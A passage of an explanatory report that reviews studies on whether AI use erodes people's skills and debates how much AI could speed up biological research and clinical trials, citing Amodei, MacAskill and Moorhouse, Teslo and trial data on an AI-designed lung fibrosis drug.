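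Other experiments found that AI left people worse off. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students who never had AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no clear loss in the exam.

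Using AI can make people worse at working without it within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, that took the AI away partway through without warning. In an experiment on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. That difference of 0.2 standard deviations is enough to move an average person down to about the 42nd percentile. The drop was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and gave up on 13%, while people who had worked alone gave up on 7%. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. However, pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so people lost no money by giving up,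 and students with an exam ahead of them might persist for longer.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among software developers learning to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The group with AI also didn't save a significant amount of time, according to Anthropic's account of the trial. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill reviewers need most as AI writes more of it.

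But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in a randomly chosen half of the laboratory sessions. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students from those sessions scored 0.28 SD higher than the others, which would take an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. The gains faded for the few who had simply let the AI write the essay.

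People can learn more with AI even while doing less work. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,238 people had a short lesson on good writing, and some then practised by rewriting a cover letter. Those who practised with an AI tool made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone. But they wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better in a test without AI, and were just as far ahead the next day. Most people who saw a description of the experiment had predicted the opposite.

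Many of these results fit the idea that AI helps people who keep doing the thinking and harms those who let the AI do it for them. But most of the experiments let people choose how to use the AI, and keener students may be the ones who ask for explanations, which weakens the evidence. The cover letter results also fit the idea poorly, because Lira and colleagues found in a further experiment that just seeing a letter the AI had improved taught people as much as practising with the tool. A good letter may show people what to aim for, whereas the answer to one fraction problem reveals little about how to solve the next. Experience could also matter. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

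People may not notice that they have lost skill while they are still using AI. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Their earlier scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

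Nobody knows how years of AI use will affect people's abilities. Fan points out that AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show whether users can later do the work alone. Trials measure this, but with a few thousand people at most, and usually over a few weeks or less. Competitive programming is a partial exception, because contest results track skill over time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of one contest website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also competed in elite contests. Contests that ban AI may give people a reason to keep learning, or they may attract people who would have kept learning anyway.

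### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Relying on AI may keep students from gaining a skill, and it could cause doctors to lose one that their patients depend on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that made this worry about doctors prominent. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI that flags suspicious spots, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After they had grown used to the AI, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

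The AI may not be the reason doctors missed more adenomas. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors might have missed more adenomas because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations at the start, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after losing it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first, so the improvement did not last once the AI was removed. The experienced doctors'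 rate hardly changed.

Thirteen doctors is a small group, and three of the seven beginners did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Still, the results are precise enough to make a drop as steep as the Polish one unlikely among these doctors. The Polish drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, and the lower bounds of the Norwegian 95% confidence intervals are 0.79 for the beginners and 0.76 for the experienced doctors. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted slightly different growths.

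### What experts and the public expect

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, asked how AI would affect people's abilities in the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 73% of the experts and 49% of the public expected AI to make people better at solving problems. Fewer expected it to make people better at making difficult decisions (58% of the experts and 37% of the public), and 39% of the public expected people to get worse at this.

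The two groups may partly be answering different questions, because "better at solving problems" can mean with AI or without it. An expert could expect people to solve more problems with AI, a voter could expect them to solve fewer without it, and both could be right. Many young Americans worry that AI weakens people's own abilities. In a survey that Lira and colleagues ran with Gallup in October 2025, 63% of adults aged 18 to 28 agreed that AI makes people less smart, and 79% that it makes them lazier.

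Most experts (68%) and most of the public (67%) expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, 51% expect this. Experiments on code, fractions and cover letters can't show whether they are right.

An earlier survey, Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), asked 301 experts about changes over the following decade. The most common view was that people would get better at solving problems and making decisions, but the experts also expected mostly negative effects on people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas and on their confidence in their own abilities.

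## How much faster could biology advance if AI did the research?

Treatments such as anti-ageing drugs and safer gene editors start as research findings, so they can't arrive faster than the research behind them. The best-known estimate of how fast that research could go comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) predicts that powerful AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

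Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" is more demanding than Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer. The 5 to 10 years begin once such a system exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

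### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei expects AI to work as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field, and commonly object that it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei thinks this objection misjudges the role AI would play.

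His tenfold figure rests on a claim about where progress comes from. About one major discovery a year, he estimates, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure living things or to alter them precisely. His examples include CRISPR (a tool for editing genes), mRNA vaccines, cheap genome sequencing, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. Amodei thinks such discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. In his terms, the returns to intelligence are high, meaning that more or better thinking would make this work go much faster. He gives three reasons:

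1. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, and often the same people make several. That suggests skill, whereas a random search through slow experiments would spread success more widely.
2. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
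3. Successful projects are often small, or afterthoughts that few people believed in, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.

He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds of them at once.

Amodei's reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. A scientist who makes one famous discovery attracts money, students and equipment that help with the next. Biologists spent part of the 25 years before CRISPR editing in the laboratory finding out what the bacterial system did, so a shortage of insight doesn't explain the whole delay. Making major discoveries ten times as often also wouldn't necessarily speed up biology tenfold. If they account for half of progress and the rest continues at its current rate, biology as a whole speeds up 5.5 times (½ × 10 + ½). Amodei gets to ten because he thinks nearly everything else in biology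 and medicine follows from those discoveries.

He also lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not supply the measurements.
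- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, trial requirements and people's habits slow things down, and an AI that respected them would have to wait too.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

In biology, the first three limits matter most until a treatment reaches clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for instance by finding a test in cells that replaces a test in live animals. But they still make him doubt that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because he thinks that every line of research has a minimum delay but that AI could run an enormous number of lines at the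 same time.

Some readers found Amodei too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing that it will stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because other limits will take over. He and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about how soon more intelligence will stop speeding up research.

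### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure from economics, using a standard equation for how research produces new technology:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and S is research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. α is a constant. The other two numbers determine how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks.

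λ covers what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number does not double progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, which means that 100 times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast.

β covers "fishing out". People find the easy ideas first, and the remaining ones take more work. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the progress that the same researchers can make by about four-fifths. The estimate comes from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

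In normal times, research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. A century of progress in a decade requires technology to grow ten times as fast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the effort this takes in three steps:

1. To reach ten times the normal speed at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To stay at that speed, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers now use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by another 29 or so.
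3. Together, 21.5 × 29 gives about 620.

So the decade requires roughly 600 times today's research effort, or nearer 1,100 times if growth compounds continuously, as the equation implies. Both figures are far smaller than the increase they project from AI. In their conservative case, power shortages have stopped the largest training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year once AI matches the combined work of human researchers, making it about ten million times larger after a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of technological progress, though solving the equation continuously gives about 280. The two kinds of diminishing returns are severe, since ten million times the effort produces only about a thirtyfold speed-up, but the projected growth in AI is large enough to outweigh them.

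The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the problem and add physical work and equipment to the equation, with thinking given a weight of 0.7, roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If laboratories did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 10,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Their conservative case clears that easily too. (At this point their text gives the growth in AI effort as ten billion-fold, but their own table has ten million.)

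This version of the equation assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. But Demirer and colleagues found that in software, even unlimited AI output would raise the final result only a little. If experiments limit biology the way code review limits software, the 10,000-fold figure is far too low, and past some point no amount of thinking would be enough.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic assumption, that AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, leaving experiments that must run one after another. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. With ten million times the effort, technology grows by 19.6% a year instead of 1.5%, about 13 times as fast. But this is the rate at the end of the decade, when effort peaks.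 Averaged over the decade, progress is about seven times as fast, which amounts to 70 years of progress in ten, and this calculation ignores "fishing out", the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

A bigger difficulty for human enhancement is that MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is an average over all technology. They point out that it could happen with no progress in medicine if fields such as mathematics moved fast enough. They expect drug development to speed up less. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still not know when a drug against ageing will arrive.

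### When experiments set the pace

The time experiments take limits how much AI can speed up research by thinking faster. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent on thinking (reading, planning, analysing, writing up) and 40 on experiments. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster, it would take about four days, but the experiments would still take 40 weeks. The whole project would go only about 2.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only about four more days.

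The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, experiments must take up less than about 9% of the original time for the whole project to go ten times faster. A project that mines existing data may meet that condition, but a study of how long mice live can't.

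Speeding up the experiments as well changes the answer a great deal:

| Experiments in the imaginary project | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed as before | 40.6 weeks | 2.5 times |
| Twice as fast | 20.6 weeks | 4.9 times |
| Five times as fast | 8.6 weeks | 11.6 times |

Amodei's tenfold gain thus depends partly on faster laboratory work. Even after AI has removed most of the thinking time, the experiments in this project would have to run a little over four times as fast.

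The easiest way to speed up research is to run more experiments in parallel. A laboratory that tests ten molecules at once doesn't have to wait for the first to fail before trying the second. If AI ran a hundred 40-week projects at the same time, biology would gain a hundred results in 40 weeks, which is how Amodei can expect so much progress even though each project has a fixed minimum delay. A patient who needs one particular treatment gains less, because the steps that lead to it may have to happen in order.

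AI could also reduce the number of rounds of experiments a project needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most useful ones and studying the results. A project that reached its answer in five rounds instead of ten would halve its waiting time, even if each round took just as long.

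Robotic laboratories could run day and night, but they can be prohibitively expensive and so far can do only a narrow range of work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says that most of the experiments these laboratories can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

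Experiments also fail in ways that a robot may not notice. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, quotes the researcher Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing for no obvious reason. After six months, his laboratory found that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an unexpected oily film.

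McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, and looks for ways to make them faster and cheaper. Much of the delay comes from routine work, such as copying a gene's DNA and inserting it into living cells, which researchers usually have to do before they can test the gene and which takes up to a week. They often grow the DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides in less than half that time. Doubling the growth rate could take a day or two off many experiments. Human cells are harder to work with quickly because they divide only about once a day.

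The price of DNA limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Making one letter of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and costs about 10 cents now, but the price stopped falling around 2020. At 10 cents a letter, the gene for a large protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300. If an AI designed 10,000 such proteins, making the genes for all of them would cost about $3 million. McCarty thinks cutting the price another hundredfold could be one of the best ways to speed up experiments.

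Computer models of cells could help most, because simulated experiments don't require waiting for cells to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry. McCarty wants a "virtual cell" that behaves like a real one, but argues that biologists must first measure far more of what real cells do. They can't yet reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli*, and they don't know what hundreds of the bacterium's own genes do. Animals are even more confusing. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest seemed normal.

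McCarty's order of events, with measurement first and simulation later, is more convincing for whole cells. It implies that AI would speed up biology modestly at first and much more once the models are good enough to trust. Work on bacteria and cells in dishes should benefit first, and research on ageing should be among the last to benefit because ageing unfolds over a lifetime.

### Why better tools have not brought more drugs

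Biology's tools have already improved enormously, but medicine has benefited less than hoped. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to about $700 in 2021, according to McCarty. Yet The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that the number of new drugs approved each year is still around 50.

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, developing a drug becomes about 100 times as expensive over 60 years. They called the pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement in computer chips. Scannell has since shown that the decline continued through the Human Genome Project and the first wave of AI drug discovery. He responds to claims that AI is about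 to revolutionise the industry by pointing out that drugs became more expensive to develop even as computers became faster.

Bloom's figures imply that the research effort needed to keep technology growing at the same rate across the whole economy has doubled about every 21 years. The cost of developing a new drug has doubled every nine years. The comparison is rough, since the first is measured in researchers and the second in dollars, but it suggests that MacAskill and Moorhouse's century-in-a-decade model assumes diminishing returns that are too mild for medicine.

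How much AI can do about Eroom's law depends on its cause. An AI with better ideas for drugs would help directly if scientists were running out of good ones, but The Century of Biology, a newsletter by a biotech investor, accepts that the main cause is the rising cost of clinical trials. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimates that research before human trials takes only 7% of what companies spend on developing a drug, while the three phases of clinical trials take about 68%. At those shares, making the earlier research free and instant would cut spending by 7%. Ben Liu, who runs the drug company Formation Bio, recalls that when he offered a promising drug to a large pharmaceutical firm, he was told the firm already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

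The investor, who has a financial stake in the answer, argues that the 7% figure understates the importance of discovery. Early research determines which drugs enter trials, and most of the waste comes from the ones that fail. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are already two to three times as likely to succeed. If AI improved the choice of drugs by the same factor again, the same trials would produce two to three times as many medicines. At the historical rate, that would undo only 9 to 14 years of decline. A reversal on Amodei's scale would need much better drugs and cheaper trials. Amodei expects better drugs to help make trials cheaper, because regulators can approve a drug more easily when it works very well.

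AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, shows how a great advance at one step of research can leave the other steps as slow as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold produced in one year what experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce. Drug approvals have not jumped since, but this is not yet a fair test, because a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction could easily still be in development. But biologists who know a protein's shape still have to find out what happens when a drug blocks the protein in a living person.

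### What AI researchers have found so far

Google's AI co-scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses, is the closest existing system to Amodei's virtual biologist. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes two of its medical results. In work with Stanford University on liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, the system identified three new targets among the molecules that control which genes are active and suggested existing drugs that act on them. Laboratory experiments supported these proposals. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it proposed new uses for approved drugs. Cancer specialists chose some of the proposals to test, and experiments outside the body confirmed the predictions.

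These are real discoveries, and reusing an approved drug saves time because doctors already know a lot about its safety. But the specialists picked which leukaemia ideas to test, so the results don't show how many of the system's other ideas were bad. A drug that works on cancer cells in a dish may still fail in a patient. Amodei bases his prediction on discoveries of new tools, like CRISPR, that make much other research possible, and neither result is of that kind.

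Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concludes that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short". Its chapter on science adds that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields that already have good data, such as protein structure. This fits McCarty's argument that measurement has to come first. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for governments and research funders is how to test the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

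Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics who use ChatGPT and found that 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, more than half of the average scientist's research messages concerned reading and writing. The survey also measured expectations rather than results, since it asked 250 people about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026).

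Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could increase scientific output. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, today's AI could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and AI that did everything except physical work could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The researchers present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI was least able to do, which included most physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Even in Anthropic's own study, the scenarios that exceed Amodei's tenfold gain are in fields that need few experiments.

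*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, provides the best evidence of what has already changed. It included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 40 hours, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. But Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking that the AI was right.

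About 41% of the scientists surveyed said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, Hall reports, and some 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. This matches the bottleneck calculation for the case where thinking speeds up and testing does not. The survey covered many fields besides biology, and it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. A backlog can still be useful, because a laboratory with more ideas can test better ones if it can tell which they are. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof against formal rules, Hall notes, but biologists have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about what it does.

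## How long would it take to show that a treatment works in people?

Treatments that work in cells and animals often fail in people, and testing them in people usually takes longer than the laboratory research that produced them. Companies test drugs in three phases of clinical trials. In Phase I, a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and see how the body handles it. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase III repeats that test in a much larger group, and regulators rely mainly on its results when deciding whether to approve the drug.

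Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives pass rates of 52% for Phase I and 28.9% for Phase II. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo gives a rate of 57.8% for Phase III in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). At these rates, out of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 52 reach Phase II, 15 reach Phase III and 9 pass it. BIO, the American biotech industry's trade group, puts the chance of approval at 7.9% for drugs that entered Phase I in the decade to 2020, and the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Phase II takes the longest, at about 3.6 years. The chance of approval has since fallen to 6.7%, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024).

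AI could raise the share of drugs that succeed and shorten the trials. Amodei and Teslo disagree about how much a higher success rate would itself shorten trials.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that worked very well would be much easier to judge.

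Statistics supports him on the number of patients. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about this many people in each group:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, in standard deviations of whatever the trial measures. A trial of the size the formula gives has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Making the effect ten times larger cuts the number of people needed per group by a factor of 100, from 1,600 for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations to 16 for an effect of 1.

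Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. Vaccines approved in the five years before the pandemic had taken a median of more than nine years. He thinks even nine months was too slow and that two would arguably have been enough. But the vaccines were unusually easy to test. The virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups, and protection began within weeks of the injection. Most chronic diseases, and ageing above all, develop far more slowly.

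Amodei concludes from this that a drug might take about a year from start to finish, which is short enough to fit his 5-to-10-year forecast.

Teslo quotes Amodei as suggesting in an early 2026 interview that trials might take one year. In the transcript, his interviewer, Patel, supposes a year, while Amodei says that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo's criticism still applies to a view Amodei has held, since he wrote "~1 year" himself in 2024.

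### Teslo's reply

Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success, which AI may well improve, with the time a trial takes to produce its data, which depends largely on factors unrelated to the drug's quality. A company has to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients across ten hospitals, satisfy regulators whose requirements are often unclear, and then wait for patients' bodies to respond. She compares this to London's housing shortage, which persists even though builders have known for centuries how to build houses.

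Teslo argues that trials produce knowledge as well as testing whether drugs work. Phase III trials mostly confirm what a drug does, but early trials show how it behaves in a human body and how the disease responds. AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Before they could design drugs so almost certain to work that trials became a formality, they would need much more data from people, which only trials can supply. So although better AI could speed up trials, it also depends on faster trials.

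Her main example is osteoporosis, the loss of bone that mostly affects women after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone and responds to drugs much as these women do. As a result, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs that enter Phase III succeed, compared with 57.8% of all drugs. This high chance of success has not been enough to draw many companies into the field, and only two new drugs remain in late-stage development.

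The cause is the cost of Phase III trials. Companies have to show that a new drug prevents fractures, and even people with weak bones don't break them often. The trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

To see where such numbers come from, suppose 3% of people on the existing treatment break a bone over three years, and a new drug cuts that by a quarter, to 2.25%. By the formula above, the trial would need roughly 7,300 people in each group, or about 14,500 in all. If the drug instead prevented 90% of the fractures, about 700 people in all would be enough. If the company still enrolled 14,500, and the drug worked at once, the difference would be clear within a few months.

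So the osteoporosis case doesn't quite answer Amodei's argument, which was about drugs with very large effects. The rat makes it easier to predict whether a drug will work, but it doesn't make the drug's effect larger. Teslo is right that a trial isn't shorter just because the drug is likely to work, but a very large effect can shorten it if the effect appears soon after treatment starts. She acknowledges that researchers sometimes stop a trial early because a drug is clearly working, but she doesn't consider this a general solution.

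A reader defended Amodei more directly in the comments Asimov Press published with her article. The reader argued that Teslo was thinking of today's narrow drug-design programs, whereas the AI Amodei has in mind might invent much faster ways to test drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown in a lab from a patient's own cells. And if every patient in a drug trial were healthy by every measure after a few months, few people would insist on 15 years of follow-up.

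The last point is persuasive for diseases with symptoms that can disappear. The reader also claimed that an AGI would need no more data to design a drug than human researchers do. That is less reassuring, because about nine in ten of the drugs that human researchers send into trials fail. Researchers would also have to see about 300 of a simulation's predictions in a row come true in patients before they could be confident that it is right at least 99% of the time. Teslo's loop would therefore still apply, at least for the first several years.

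### What surrogate endpoints could save

Teslo and Amodei agree that one remedy is to measure something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters, such as bone density in place of fractures. Every participant has a bone density to measure, but only a few will break a bone, so a trial that uses density can be much smaller and shorter.

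Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Teslo, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%, partly because more of the patent term remains. By the same reasoning, if AI made drugs better without making trials faster, companies would put more money into diseases with quick trial results than into ageing.

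The Century of Biology presents a thought experiment in which hundreds of new surrogates make many trials five times as fast, trials cost a tenth as much, and regulators review an application in three months instead of a year or more. The question is whether approvals could then rise from about 50 drugs a year to about 500. The increase in speed would shorten a five-year fracture trial to one year, which is about what Amodei had in mind.

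Getting regulators to accept a surrogate can take longer than the trials it would shorten. The effort for bone density lasted 12 years, which Teslo attributes to problems with data sharing and incentives rather than to the science. Companies kept their trial data separate, and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could use for free. AI could help find candidate surrogates and check them against old trials, if researchers could get the data.

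A surrogate can also mislead, because a drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. One commenter on Teslo's article feared that companies would advertise drugs as effective when nobody had checked whether they worked. Someone replied that some disappointing drugs would be acceptable if patients got more good ones overall. Amodei sees the same danger for ageing, and thinks the most important thing missing may be a marker of ageing that stays reliable even when researchers are trying to improve patients' scores on it.

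### Faster rules

Some of the delay comes before a trial begins. In the United States, a company usually has to satisfy both an ethics board and the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone. In Australia, an ethics committee that includes scientific reviewers approves most early trials, and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. People in the industry told Teslo that trial sites there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. She wants the United States to copy this system for most conventional drugs. Doing so would speed up the early trials that AI most needs to learn from, but it would not shorten Phase III, which takes years.

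Amodei also wants reform. He told Patel that AI will discover drugs so quickly that the approval process will get "jammed up", and that much of the process was built for drugs that barely work. So the two sides are closer on policy than they appear.

Montana has gone further than Australia. Under a law it passed in 2025, licensed clinics can sell treatments that have completed Phase I but lack FDA approval. That could bring an enhancement to customers many years sooner. But by BIO's figures, only about 15% of drugs that pass Phase I are eventually approved, so most of the treatments these clinics could sell would probably turn out not to work well enough, or not to be safe enough.

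AI can make trials somewhat cheaper by matching patients to studies, choosing hospitals and drafting paperwork. There is plenty of room for savings. The Century of Biology reports that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the drug company Regeneron started in 1988, and can now cost as much as $500,000. But companies can be reluctant to try cheaper designs, according to a reply in the comments on Teslo's article, and no wearable device can yet replace a blood test.

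### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Rentosertib has gone further in trials than any other drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI program to pick the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical development took about 18 months. Insilico puts the usual time for this stage at two and a half to four years. A Phase I trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

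*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in patients. For 12 weeks, 71 people in China were randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo. Three groups of 18 took different doses, and 17 people took the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. In the group on the highest single dose, 83% had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

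The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an improvement would be important. But a rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference between the groups of anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. This dose also had the best result of the three tested, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

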